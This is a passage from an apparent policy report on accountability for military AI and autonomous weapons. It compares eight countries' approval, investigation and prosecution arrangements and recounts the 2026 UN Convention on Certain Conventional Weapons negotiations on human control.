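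Definite duties would also help foreign victims, who may have little they can enforce under present law. The first Additional Protocol requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target, but the United States has not joined it, and American courts often hold that treaties give individuals no right to sue. The crane driver's daughter might therefore overcome every procedural obstacle and then find that no enforceable rule had been broken.

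Vladeck calls his plan "at best a least-worst solution". Besides the secrecy of such cases, he admits the risk that a court might uphold an unlawful strike and set a harmful precedent. He also recognises that many people who would accept such cases for planned killings far from a battlefield would reject them for ordinary combat. Congress could start with planned strikes and require judges to publish as much of their reasoning as possible. If a published ruling found that a 16-month-old image was not enough, a legal adviser could cite it when telling the next officer to get a new one. Congress should also allow real compensation, since a family that has lost its only income needs more than $1. The government already makes condolence payments and can afford them.

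## How national arrangements compare

An officer who approves a wrongful strike may have to explain it to her superior in one country, to a civilian prosecutor in another, and to nobody in a third. A country's written rules are a poor guide to whom she will answer to, if anyone, because a strict policy may have no one to enforce it. "Unknown" in the table means the government has published too little for outsiders to tell.

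| Country | Who approves a system | Who authorises its use | Who investigates harm | Who prosecutes | Do courts hear claims? | What the state publishes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The armed service, plus senior officials for non-exempt autonomous weapons | Commander with delegated authority | The armed forces | Military prosecutors | Rarely | Weapons directive, yearly casualty report |
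| Britain | Depends on the AI's risk rating, up to ministers | Commander, sometimes a minister | Service police, with no formal procedure for civilian harm | Military prosecutors outside the chain of command | Sometimes | AI rules, summary of compliance |
| Israel | Army and defence ministry; criteria unknown | Commander, with a legal adviser for planned attacks | Army fact-finding body, then military police | Military Advocate General | On policy, but seldom for damages | Outline of procedures, some findings |
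| Germany | Defence ministry | Parliament for the deployment, commander for the attack | Civilian prosecutors, parliamentary inquiries | Civilian prosecutors | Yes, with little success | Deployment mandates, court rulings |
| Australia | Defence department and armed services | Commander | Inspector-general, civilian investigators for Afghanistan | Civilian prosecutors for war crimes | Largely untested | AI policy, but no standard for AI-recommended targets |
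| China | Bodies under the Central Military Commission; criteria unknown | Commander; rules on AI unknown | Military bodies; practice unknown | Military prosecutors | Hardly | Diplomatic papers |
| Russia | Defence ministry; criteria unknown | Commander; degree of autonomy unclear | Military investigators | Military prosecutors | No realistic route for Ukrainian victims | General principles |
| Ukraine | Defence ministry, by a shortened wartime procedure | Commander | State investigators | Civilian prosecutors | Yes, but results for AI strikes unknown | Selected strike videos |

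In all eight countries, a military commander gives the order to attack. The countries differ much more in what someone outside the commander's unit can require a particular person to do, such as sign an approval, hand over a log or answer questions under oath.

### Britain's AI rules

Britain's main rules on military AI are in the UK Ministry of Defence's JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024). They cover much more than the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. They apply to software that is not part of a weapon, including programs that recognise objects in surveillance video or help staff plan an attack, and even a language model in a personnel office. A British version of Maven would therefore need approval under the same rules as an armed drone. The rules exclude search engines and low-risk office tools.

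Staff must rate each use of AI by how likely it is to cause ethical harm and how serious the harm would be. The rating determines who has to approve that use.

| Ethical risk | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The ministry's second permanent secretary, a very senior civil servant, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A committee for the whole of defence |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the army |

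The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), which discusses American policy, recommends tiered control requirements for high-risk functions, because a flexible standard such as "appropriate" judgement could otherwise become a formality.

A weakness of the British ratings is that they measure the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. An automatic gun near a civilian flight path might be rated a severe risk on its own but a moderate one with an operator watching for light aircraft. The army could then approve it without asking anyone outside the army. This is reasonable if somebody has tested how well operators spot aircraft. But if the operator usually has three other screens to watch, the rating is too low, and the army, which wants the gun, still makes the decision itself.

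Weapons also need a legal review, which serving military lawyers carry out at the ministry's doctrine centre. Their conclusions go into the instructions for using the weapon, according to *Autonomous Weapons*, Parallel Parliament's record of a government answer to parliament.

JSP 936 requires staff to state, for each setting in which forces will use a system, where people exercise control and who is ultimately responsible. Staff must check this again when the setting changes. Having a name to start from would be very useful to an investigator. The rules also require a system to be withdrawn from use if it behaves outside acceptable bounds, but they do not specify who must switch it off.

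A covering note describes the document as "the aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how they will comply. An officer who missed a requirement could therefore reply that her unit was still working towards it, which would be hard to disprove.

### What a Responsible AI Senior Officer must do

Each main British defence organisation must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer, or RAISO. By October 2025, 17 organisations had one, including the three armed services, the nuclear weapons establishment and a steelmaker owned by the Ministry of Defence. The officer must ensure that the organisation assesses its AI properly and that people know whom to tell about a problem. Every year the organisation's board must send the second permanent secretary a statement of compliance, supported by auditable evidence.

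Two of the RAISO's other duties could matter a great deal after a mistake. When software moves from a laboratory to the army, the army's RAISO must understand and accept the risk of using it. When Britain uses an ally's AI, the RAISO must be satisfied, through delegates if necessary, that it meets British policy. The Australian officer who had 90 seconds to act on an ally's recommendation did not know who had accepted the software on her country's behalf, but a British officer in her position could find out, at least in principle.

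The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the first public report on Responsible AI Senior Officers (RAISOs), calls the role "strategic and facilitative" and excludes responsibility for testing individual systems or deploying them in operations. A RAISO does not command anyone in an attack. If an army drone attacked a tractor after misidentifying it as a tank, the permanent secretary could ask the army's RAISO whether a proper process for assessing the software existed. The commander would have to explain why she sent the drone, and the project's senior owner why he thought the tests were good enough. The RAISO's title could mislead a bereaved family into thinking that officer was responsible for the attack.

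The 2025 report describes Britain's work on responsible AI as "at a formative stage". Over half of the organisations had introduced training or guidance on AI ethics, and some were not yet using AI. The ministry published a summary of the RAISOs' statements, with few details about particular systems. The summary includes the army's wish for governance that is not "overly bureaucratic", but omits which weapons received a severe rating and whether anyone refused one. Later guidance on the rules, which the law firm Burges Salmon has described, covers an AI system's whole life and treats risk management as continuous.

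### Pressure to relax the British rules

In May 2026 Britain's armed forces minister, Al Carns, said the country needed the ability to "take the human out of the loop when required". The Financial Times article *UK military looks at allowing lethal strikes without human approval* reports that some officials want human involvement in choosing targets to become optional. Carns said his own view fitted existing policy. He may be right, because the policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement", which need not mean that a person approves each target. He also said that some British missiles already fly ahead, identify targets and strike them.

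Making human involvement optional would be a much bigger change. A month earlier, another defence minister, Luke Pollard, had ruled out any autonomous capability without context-appropriate human involvement, according to Parallel Parliament's *Armed Forces* (2026). Both ministers' statements can fit the policy only because "context-appropriate" is so broad that it could describe an officer who looks at every target or one who chose a search area two hours earlier.

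The Financial Times linked this debate to a review that the UK Ministry of Defence began in February. The ministry's *Review of the regulatory system governing uncrewed and autonomous systems in defence* (2026) is narrower than that debate. It concerns safety and operating rules that apply while companies develop, test and deploy uncrewed systems, and it never mentions who selects targets. The ministry wants regulation that is "as permissive and simple as possible". It gave companies and others three weeks to respond, and asked for examples of rules that had taken too much of their time or money, but not for examples of rules that were too weak.

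No outcome of the review appears to be public. Such a review could affect human control without changing the text of JSP 936. If it shortened trials, for instance, an officer might have to set a drone's search area without knowing how often the drone confuses tractors with tanks.

### Civilian harm in Britain and the United States

Britain has quite detailed rules for approving military AI but very little procedure for finding out whether it has killed the wrong person. The Ministry of Defence's published summary, *UK MOD Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR) Baseline Study 2024/25* (2026), says that legal duties to protect civilians are part of how the forces plan and conduct operations. The ministry will not publish the full study, but according to Airwars' *The UK Ministry of Defence admits it lacks tools to track* (2026), the study found no central register of civilian harm and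 no formal procedure for tracking or investigating it. Britain had such systems in Iraq and Afghanistan but let them fall into disuse.

In ten years of bombing the Islamic State group in Iraq and Syria, Britain accepted that it had killed one civilian. Airwars' *Secrecy around UK military civilian harm ‘risks undermining public confidence’* describes how Airwars went to a tribunal to obtain the Ministry of Defence's assessments of that death. It lost, although the judges criticised the lack of any published procedure. The ministry has no tracking system, so it cannot easily tell whether the low count reflects careful targeting.

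Knowing who approved a strike does not guarantee an explanation either. In 2015 the defence secretary, Michael Fallon, authorised a drone strike that killed Reyaad Khan, a British citizen in Syria. Parliament's intelligence committee saw much of the intelligence about Khan, but complained that the government would not show it the papers on which ministers had based their decision. An inquiry led by a judge can investigate more thoroughly. The one into alleged unlawful killings by British special forces in Afghanistan can compel witnesses to appear, but it exists only because a minister chose to set it up.

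The United States has nearly the opposite problem. Federal law requires the Department of War (DoW), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, to have a policy on civilian harm. The department publishes a yearly report on civilian casualties, and its inspector general can check whether officials follow the policy. The inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoW's Implementation of the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2026) left two recommendations open because the under secretary for policy and the vice director of the Joint Staff had not fully addressed them. According to Lawfare, the inspector general found that the department might not be complying with its policy.

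The inspector can identify the officials who must respond and keep asking them for an answer. No one in Britain has a comparable duty for civilian harm. But the inspector cannot make the officials agree, and Hegseth's cuts left few specialists to carry out the policy. In a May 2026 comparison, Airwars found that the United States had retreated from its commitments to protect civilians, while Britain remained "uncommitted". It found major improvements in the Netherlands, where the Hawija case had embarrassed the government for years.

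### Israel's double role for one lawyer

Israeli procedures separate planned attacks from those on targets that appear suddenly. For a planned attack, intelligence staff prepare a file, other staff check it and estimate the harm to civilians, and a legal adviser gives an opinion. A commander then decides whether to attack, and if the expected harm is greater, a more senior commander must generally decide. An attack on a target that appears suddenly may go ahead without a legal adviser.

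In Israel, military legal advisers belong to a corps under the Military Advocate General and do not answer to the commanders they advise. The army treats their opinions on questions of law as binding, so on paper a legal adviser can make a colonel call off a planned strike. In most other armed forces, a commander may reject a lawyer's advice and take the consequences.

A binding legal opinion is only as good as the rules it applies. The Lieber Institute cites reports that Israeli rules in Gaza allowed up to 20 civilian deaths in an attack on a low-ranking Hamas member. If lawyers had accepted such a limit, an adviser who checked that an attack stayed within it would have followed the procedure correctly. The limit would probably have mattered much more than her check.

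The Military Advocate General also decides whether to prosecute. After a suspicious strike, a fact-finding body that the army set up in 2014 collects evidence and passes it to her. She can order a criminal investigation by the military police, and lawyers under her command bring any charges. So she may have to decide whether an attack was a crime after her own advisers had told the commander that it was lawful.

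This conflict of interest is worst when the policy itself is at fault. The Advocate General can prosecute an officer who ignored a rule without embarrassing her department, but prosecuting one who followed a rule her lawyers approved would amount to accusing them. Cases involving AI are likely to be of the second kind, since the main choices concern the software's thresholds and how much corroboration a target needs.

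Defenders of the Advocate General's double role say that prosecutors who understand targeting make better decisions, and that Israel's civilian attorney general also advises the government while heading the prosecution service. A state commission under the retired judge Jacob Turkel examined the arrangement in 2013. It recommended more protection for the Advocate General's independence and more supervision by the attorney general, but not splitting the job. Germany has a milder version, in which military legal advisers often handle disciplinary cases too.

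Israel's record is mixed. On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven workers of the charity World Central Kitchen in Gaza. Four days later the army published its main findings, dismissed two officers and reprimanded three senior commanders. That was much faster than the response to Kunduz or Minab, although most of the dead were foreigners whose governments demanded answers. The head of the fact-finding body was a reserve general who also ran Rafael, a large Israeli arms company. The army's investigations of the 2014 Gaza war appear to have led to charges against only three soldiers, over stolen money.

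Israel's Military Advocate General is both the army's chief prosecutor and the head of its legal advisers, so trouble in one role affects the other. In October 2025 the Advocate General, Yifat Tomer-Yerushalmi, resigned after admitting that she had approved the leak of a video of soldiers allegedly abusing a detainee, a case her prosecutors were pursuing. Her resignation left the army without a head for either function.

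### Germany's parliament and civilian prosecutors

The German government needs the consent of the Bundestag, the lower house of parliament, to send armed forces on an operation abroad. The Constitutional Court derived this rule from the constitution in 1994, and a 2005 law sets out the procedure. In its request, the government must state the mission, its area and legal basis, the maximum number of soldiers, their capabilities, the duration and the cost. The Bundestag can accept or reject the request but cannot amend it. In an emergency, the government may send troops first, but it must withdraw them if the Bundestag then refuses consent. The Bundestag can revoke its consent later.

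The defence minister therefore has to explain each deployment, usually once a year, to the Bundestag, which can end it. The Bundestag does not control particular attacks. A mandate for 500 soldiers with armed drones would not set a minimum confidence score for the software, but members could ask the minister what the minimum was and refuse to renew the mandate until they got an answer. Large defence contracts also go to the Bundestag's budget committee, which can ask the same question before the army buys the drones.

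Germany has no military criminal courts. Its constitution would allow them for forces abroad, but no government has set them up. The federal prosecutor general, a civilian, deals with suspected war crimes, and civilian prosecutors in Kempten, Bavaria, deal with most other offences by soldiers abroad. The prosecutor general is independent of the army but not entirely of the government, because the justice minister can give him instructions.

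Civilian prosecutors have not been especially severe. Germany's prosecutor general opened a formal investigation of Colonel Klein, who ordered the bombing of the fuel tankers near Kunduz, in March 2010 and closed it in April. German law makes excessive civilian harm a war crime only if the attacker expected that harm with certainty, and the prosecutor accepted that Klein thought the people at the tankers were insurgents. The army did not discipline him either, and he later became a general.

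The people who handled information about the bombing afterwards faced more serious consequences. Within three months, the most senior general and a top defence ministry official lost their posts because the ministry had withheld reports of civilian deaths. Franz Josef Jung, defence minister at the time of the bombing, resigned from the cabinet. The Bundestag's defence committee then turned itself into a committee of inquiry and questioned Klein, ministers and officials. A quarter of the committee's members can demand such an inquiry, so the governing parties cannot block one by outvoting the opposition.

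Under German law, many people had to explain themselves, although none were convicted. The power to require an explanation could be more useful than the power to convict when software makes a mistake, because the mistake may involve no crime.

### Australia's controls from design to use

Australia spreads human control of weapons across many stages. In 2019, it described to other governments a "system of control" that starts with the law and the weapon's design, continues through testing, legal review, training, rules of engagement and the order to attack, and ends with an assessment of what happened. Australia argues that a commander's choices during an attack depend on what many others have already done. For example, she cannot set a sensible search area for a drone over farmland if nobody has tested the drone over that kind of terrain.

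That account of how armed forces work is realistic, but it describes a system in which everyone can rely on someone else's control. The tester may assume the rules of engagement will keep the drone away from farms, while the officer who writes the rules assumes the drone has passed a test there. To prevent this, a named person at each stage would have to confirm what the previous stage had established.

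The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) keeps this approach by covering every stage of the technology's life. But according to The Cove, Australia still has no published standard for targets that AI recommends, so in practice its officers follow whichever standard an ally has built into its software.

The Cove proposes that the department publish a grid of 45 cases, each with its own procedure. The grid would combine five phases of targeting, from surveillance to assessing the effects, with three speeds and three roles for AI. An officer could look up what to do when software recommends a target and also carries out the attack at short notice. Some cases would probably need only a line, and the grid would at least show which cases nobody had thought about. The Cove also raises the question of whether a new legal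 review is needed whenever engineers update, retrain or replace the model behind a decision-support tool.

Australia's strongest arrangements are for investigation, and they arose from killings in Afghanistan that did not involve AI. In 2020 an inquiry led by the judge Paul Brereton for the inspector-general of the armed forces reported credible information about 39 unlawful killings. Brereton could compel soldiers to answer questions, but prosecutors could not use a soldier's compelled answers against him. The government therefore created a separate civilian office to gather evidence for criminal trials. Progress has been slow, and police did not charge the first former soldier with murder as a war crime until 2023, more than ten years after the death.

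In 2024 the defence minister also took medals away from several officers who had commanded the units concerned. Brereton had not found that they knew of the killings, so a criminal case against them would have been very weak. Losing a medal is a mild penalty, but it was imposed for how they had commanded, and an inquiry into badly supervised software would often have to judge the same thing.

### Stated positions and practice in China

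Chinese diplomats say that weapons using AI should remain under human control and that people are responsible for them. China has joined the first Additional Protocol, so it must review new weapons, but it has not published how it does this or what the results were. Its officials have also defined an unacceptable autonomous weapon as one that nobody can stop once it has started, a definition so narrow that few real weapons would meet it.

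Outsiders can see some of what China is building. Its military parade in September 2025 included many uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and submarines, and researchers have studied thousands of its purchasing notices. These sources help show what the army wants, but rarely who must approve a target. China also has not fought a large war since 1979, so there are no recent strikes from which to judge how its officers behave.

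The Chinese Communist Party's Central Military Commission, under Xi Jinping, controls the armed forces. In most units a commander and a political commissar share leadership, and a party committee makes the major decisions. This may make it harder to identify one officer who must answer for an AI system, though the committee might also keep good records of its decisions. Military prosecutors and courts belong to the same structure. Chinese law makes it a crime for a soldier to harm innocent residents in a war zone, but it bars lawsuits against the government over acts of state in national defence.

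China clearly can punish named officers. In October 2025 it announced that the party had expelled nine senior commanders, including a vice-chairman of the Central Military Commission, mainly over corruption. These cases suggest that generals have to fear their superiors, but they give no reason to think that anyone could make a general explain the death of a foreign civilian.

### Stated positions and practice in Russia

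Russia also holds that a person remains responsible for a weapon that uses AI, and its defence ministry adopted general principles in 2022. The Financial Times reports that Russia is thought to use Lancet drones to strike autonomously in Ukraine, but that the extent of human involvement is unclear. Ukrainian intelligence describes the V2U drone as fully autonomous. Investigators who recover a drone can find a processor and recognition software inside it, but they cannot tell from those parts whether an operator approved the last attack.

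Russia's response to accusations against its soldiers is better documented. In April 2022 Ukraine accused a Russian brigade of killing civilians in Bucha, near Kyiv. Two weeks later President Vladimir Putin gave the brigade an honorary title. A law passed that March had made it a crime to spread what the state considers false information about the army. The opposition politician Ilya Yashin received eight and a half years in prison for discussing the Bucha killings on a livestream.

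Russia sometimes punishes soldiers for crimes against civilians. In 2024 a Russian military court sentenced two soldiers to life in prison for murdering a family of nine in occupied Ukraine. So Russian investigators can build a case when their superiors want one. A drone operator who killed the same family while following orders would probably face a much lower risk of punishment. A Russian journalist who asked about the operator's software could go to prison.

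### Ukraine's wartime approvals

Ukraine has strong reasons to approve weapons quickly, because both sides change radio frequencies, jammers and camouflage so often that a drone may become much less effective within months. Under martial law, the defence ministry can clear a drone for use through a shortened procedure, without completing the peacetime steps for adopting a weapon. Many units also get drones directly from manufacturers or volunteers and modify them in workshops near the front. A legal review of every change would be nearly impossible, and it is unclear how many changes are reviewed.

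Jamming also explains much of the drones' autonomy. A simple drone usually crashes or misses when its operator loses the video link. Many newer drones are semi-autonomous: the operator selects a target while the link still works, and software steers the last few hundred metres. However, Semafor's *Militaries mull the use of AI in war* (2026) reports that AI-guided drones in Ukraine can increasingly choose their own targets when jamming prevents direct control. One Ukrainian model, the Saker Scout, looks for infantry and 47 categories of military equipment, according to the Financial Times.

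On 7 May 2026 two Ukrainian drones heading for a Russian oil facility hit one in Latvia instead. Ukraine blamed Russian electronic interference. The Financial Times reports another theory under discussion in the Latvian military, that jamming disrupted the drones and they locked on to the wrong facility on their own. If so, the recognition software may have worked, since it found an oil facility. Investigators would then need to find out why the drones could attack without confirming which country they were in. The drones destroyed themselves, so the answer may depend on whether the unit kept a copy of their settings.

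Ukraine has an unusual source of records in the strike videos that drone units upload to earn points, which they can exchange for more drones and other equipment. Staff check the videos before awarding the points. The system encourages units to document their successes, but crews gain nothing by uploading videos of strikes that hit civilian objects, such as a tractor. The ministry could change this fairly easily by requiring video of every attack and deducting points for missing videos.

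Ukraine's legal arrangements are more demanding than its approvals. Civilian prosecutors and ordinary courts handle crimes by soldiers, and in October 2024 parliament added command responsibility to the criminal code. Ukraine also joined the International Criminal Court from January 2025, but it used a clause of the Rome Statute to exclude war crimes by its own nationals from the court's jurisdiction for seven years. A Ukrainian commander whose drones killed civilians would therefore answer mainly to Ukrainian prosecutors, who are also handling an enormous number of alleged Russian crimes.

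Approval is urgent because Ukrainian civilians would suffer most if the army waited a year for each drone, but it does not have to be permanent. The ministry could let an approval lapse after 90 days unless the unit reports the drone's failures as well as its successes. A drone that no longer works against new jammers would have gone out of use by then anyway.

### What other countries could copy

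Any defence ministry could create senior AI officer posts like Britain's by administrative order. It could improve on the British model by publishing the officers' yearly statements and by requiring someone to report in the same way on systems in operational use. The wide scope of the British rules is just as easy to copy. The Pentagon could bring decision-support software under its directive without a constitutional change, and the House defence bill would require it to do so.

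Adopting Israel's practice of binding legal advice would also require only an order from the top of a country's armed forces. Its drawback is that a commander who must obey her lawyer can blame him afterwards. Countries that adopt it should separate the lawyers who advise from those who prosecute, and Israel could do the same by passing an ordinary law.

Australia's two-track investigation takes more work because it needs legislation, a second set of investigators and a strict barrier between those investigators and the compelled evidence. But it lets an engineer admit that he skipped a test without his confession going to prosecutors, and other bases learn of the fault sooner. This approach seems well suited to software, where the next accident may have the same cause as the last.

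The Bundestag's power over deployments is harder for other countries to copy. In Britain, governments usually let parliament debate military action first, but this is only a convention, and Theresa May's government bombed Syria in 2018 without a vote. Parliament could turn the convention into law. In the United States, a president would probably challenge such a law as an intrusion on his powers as commander-in-chief, as presidents have challenged the limits Congress set in 1973. Independent courts and prosecutors would be harder still to establish in China or Russia, because they would have to be able to defy the people who run the state.

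The right of a quarter of a committee to start an inquiry is much easier to copy. Germany's constitution guarantees it, but each house of the US Congress makes its own rules and could adopt it by a simple vote. Democrats on the armed services committees were in the minority for most of 2026 and could not summon anyone about the school in Minab unless Republicans agreed. Under the German rule, they could have begun that spring to question the officers who approved the target list.

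## What states have agreed about human responsibility

All eight countries compared above belong to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty through which states ban or restrict particular weapons. Its members have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade. They agree that people must answer for what these weapons do, but they have not agreed on a binding rule about which person must answer, or to whom.

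### A treaty that works by consensus

The convention's rules on particular weapons are in separate protocols, including ones on mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). A state has to follow only the protocols it has accepted, so a protocol on autonomous weapons would not bind Russia unless Russia joined it.

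The 128 members include the main military powers, so any rule they accept should apply to the armies most likely to use the weapons. But they decide by consensus, so a single government can block or delay a proposal. In November 2025 the members cut their yearly meeting from three days to one and finished it in 31 minutes, without a general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 5*. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) accuses some states of "weaponizing" the consensus rule to prevent progress.

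### From guiding principles to a draft

In 2016 the members set up a Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2019 they endorsed 11 guiding principles that the group had drawn up. One principle is that people remain responsible for decisions to use a weapon, because accountability cannot pass to a machine. Another is that armed forces should operate such weapons within "a responsible chain of human command and control".

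An investigator can trace a decision up a chain of command because each officer in it got their authority from someone else. But the phrase "chain of command" does not specify who must decide what. A general could sign a one-page order covering a month of autonomous attacks and claim to have complied.

The group's next substantial step was a 2023 report that applied states' legal duties to a weapon's whole life cycle (Digital Watch, *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report*, 2023) and recommended limits on targets, duration and area. The members then asked the group to formulate "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a mere declaration, so governments that wanted a treaty and those that opposed one could work on the same text.

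By December 2025 the group had a fairly detailed draft on lethal autonomous weapon systems (LAWS), the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025). The draft would ban using such a weapon if its effects "cannot be anticipated and limited" as humanitarian law requires in the circumstances. It also assigns tasks to people in the chain of command. A human must assess the legal obligations, especially when the weapon itself identifies, selects and engages targets. Those responsible for its use must be able to anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. They should receive training in what the weapon can and cannot do, and states should try to reduce automation bias.

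### What the experts adopted in September 2026

The group adopted its final report by consensus late on 4 September 2026. The adopted text differs from the December wording because delegations deleted or rewrote several provisions in the last week. Delegates discussed the changes and the remaining gaps in two meetings. The United Nations' machine transcripts of these meetings are *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), from the day before adoption, and *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, from the following week.

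| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Changes and gaps that delegates described in September |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | "Control and human judgment", which people exercise directly or indirectly |
| Legal assessment | A person assesses the legal obligations and considers ethics | Panama missed ethical considerations and practical guidance on applying judgement |
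| Limits on use | Limits on targets, time, area and number of attacks; the system may not significantly change its own mission | France missed the limit on changes that the system makes to its mission |
| Modified weapons | A new review after changes that significantly affect targeting | France and the United States both called for more work on this |
| Manufacture and transfer | States refrain from making or transferring weapons that nobody can use lawfully | The chair deleted this on 3 September |
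| Training and testing | Training for commanders and operators, and realistic tests | The chair described a requirement that people can understand the weapon's use and effects |
| Accountability | Individual accountability, and investigation of possible violations | France wanted more on how to apply accountability in practice |

Negotiators made some of these deletions very late. Türkiye was still commenting on a provision about mission parameters on the final afternoon, so negotiators may have dropped it that night. Austria complained afterwards that a few delegations had proposed fundamental changes at the last minute. The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, attributed the deletion of the provision on manufacture and transfer to a problem with one verb. Some states rejected "shall" because it sounds like a treaty, while "should" might have weakened duties that states already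 have.

Even so, this was the first time the group had agreed on what an autonomous weapon is. According to a United Nations transcript of 4 September, the chair put on record that the definition depends on what a system can do, not what it was designed for. Much as the Pentagon does, he also distinguished between cases where an operator selects a particular formation and cases where the weapon selects targets within a class.

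The emphasis on capability seems to make the definition wider than the Pentagon's. Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out a mission alone, might count as autonomous even when an operator approves each attack. The chair's explanation also contains no exception for defensive weapons, many of which the Pentagon exempts from senior approval. But the definition doesn't cover decision-support systems, because a person still decides whether to attack. The elements would therefore not have applied to the use of Maven before the strike on the school in Minab.

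### Why the order of three words mattered

Delegations argued for days about the change from "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment". In another session transcribed in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Israel objected to the old word order because it feared some readers would take it to mean that a person must keep controlling the weapon while it operates. In its view, people can also exercise judgement by designing the system, planning the mission and deciding to switch the weapon on.

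Singapore raised the same concern on practical grounds, in reply to Ireland's proposal that people retain the capacity to give effect to their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. It said nobody could do this in air defence when a threat arrives within seconds. The earlier calculation for ship defence supports Singapore's point, since the officer had at most six seconds against the faster missile.

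In *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), Human Rights Watch wanted "human" to describe both judgement and control. If the word describes only judgement, an army could argue that software supplies the control. Britain thought this partly true and harmless, because human supervision is only one of the controls an armed force needs. A digital boundary that stops a drone from leaving its search area is also a control, and it may work better than a tired operator, although somebody has to choose the boundary. Bangladesh warned that the words "directly or indirectly" could let human involvement become merely "remote or procedural".

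The Red Cross told the group that humanitarian law requires people to control a weapon's effects in a specific attack, but not necessarily to control the weapon directly. By this test, a ship's gun with a cleared field of fire is much easier to justify than a drone that searches farmland for two hours.

### No mention of courts

The December draft requires states to ensure individual accountability, prevent and suppress violations, and have "effective internal mechanisms" to investigate incidents. Because these mechanisms need only be internal, a state could let its armed forces investigate themselves. The draft does not mention courts, judges or prosecutors. It also does not require independent investigators, set a deadline, oblige states to publish their findings or give victims a right to sue.

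Delegations weakened this part further in September. The chair said he had reduced one paragraph near the end of the text, probably the one on investigations, to its essence, "without dictating or interfering in internal matters". The change is understandable, because Germany gives war-crimes cases to civilian prosecutors and the United States gives them to military ones, and neither would let a disarmament meeting reorganise its courts. But the group could have required every state to keep a decision log without changing any state's courts. Human Rights Watch noted that a draft before the group that week included measures to make autonomous weapons traceable. The chair acknowledged on 3 September that some delegations did not regard terms in a nearby paragraph as agreed legal language.

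### The arguments over new law

In September 2025, 42 states were ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text, according to the international campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots (2025). By August 2026, there were more than 70. Stop Killer Robots (2026) counts 66 members of the convention among them, just over half of the convention's membership. The supporting states' main legal argument is that humanitarian law is too general for these weapons. Austria warned that without common rules, each country will develop its own interpretation.

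In September the Red Cross repeated the proposal from its August paper, ICRC (2026), to limit the weapons to targets that are military by nature. It argued that such a target is less likely to have become civilian by the time the weapon strikes.

The United States doubts that the law needs a new standard. In 2025 it told the group that "context-appropriate human judgment and control" was a new term and not a requirement of humanitarian law, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*. It added that states interpret such phrases differently, and preferred to spell out existing rules and practical measures for following them. This objection has some force, because a vague treaty could give officers a new phrase to use without changing what they check. But Sari and the Red Cross interpret Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol differently, which suggests that existing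 law is not clear enough on its own.

American diplomats were more cooperative in September than this position suggests. They praised the definition and the paragraphs on human judgement, and asked for a mandate of several years with more meetings each year and specialist subgroups. They also proposed that states voluntarily exchange information about how they apply the law. Giving experts more time could produce better rules, but it would also suit a government that wanted to avoid a treaty.

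Russia went further and told the preparatory meeting that it saw no convincing argument for any new restriction. It accepts that human control helps to ensure lawful use, but wants each state to decide what form that control takes. It also argued that autonomous weapons could reduce harm to civilians. That may prove true of some weapons, but limits on others could still be necessary. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, China has told the experts that autonomous weapons must stay under meaningful human control. In September it asked only for a "mutually acceptable" next step.

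Türkiye joined the consensus on conditions that it read into the record on 4 September. In its view, the elements create no new obligations, and "control and human judgment" is not a new legal standard. It reads "must" in the text as referring only to duties a state already has, which matters to Türkiye because it has not joined the first Additional Protocol. It also said that nothing in the report requires anyone to share source code or training data, and that the group's work should not become the basis for a treaty.

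Türkiye is largely right about the present legal position. France, which could accept a treaty, had also reminded delegates that the text was not one. A lawyer could still cite the elements as evidence of how governments understand their existing duties. Statements like Türkiye's weaken that argument, because opposing counsel can show that at least one government agreed to the elements only on the understanding that they changed nothing.

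### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's members hold a review conference every five years, and the seventh met in Geneva from 16 November. Human Rights Watch and other groups wanted it to start negotiating a protocol, with one year to finish. About 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026). Some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Ukraine, which has more recent experience of these weapons than almost any other country, was among those that supported a protocol or were open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

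On 21 November, delegates gave the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol, Anews reports. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", though the UN secretary-general had wanted a finished treaty by the end of 2026. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. A diplomat from a country that wants new law told reporters that the result was disappointing but could have been much worse.

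The mandate goes further than the previous one, which allowed the group only to formulate elements. But the same 128 governments must agree on the result in 2028, so the states that refused a treaty in November can refuse one again.

Supporters could instead negotiate a treaty outside the convention, as governments did for the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. In October, 163 states backed a UN General Assembly committee's call for negotiations. The United States, Russia and China joined neither of the earlier bans and would probably stay out of this one. South Africa wants a negotiating mandate but has warned against leaving the convention, because competing forums could deepen the divisions. A treaty without the main military powers could still bind countries that buy or host their weapons. If the Netherlands joined, for example, its officers would have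 to follow the treaty even when American allies did not.

### What a binding text would change

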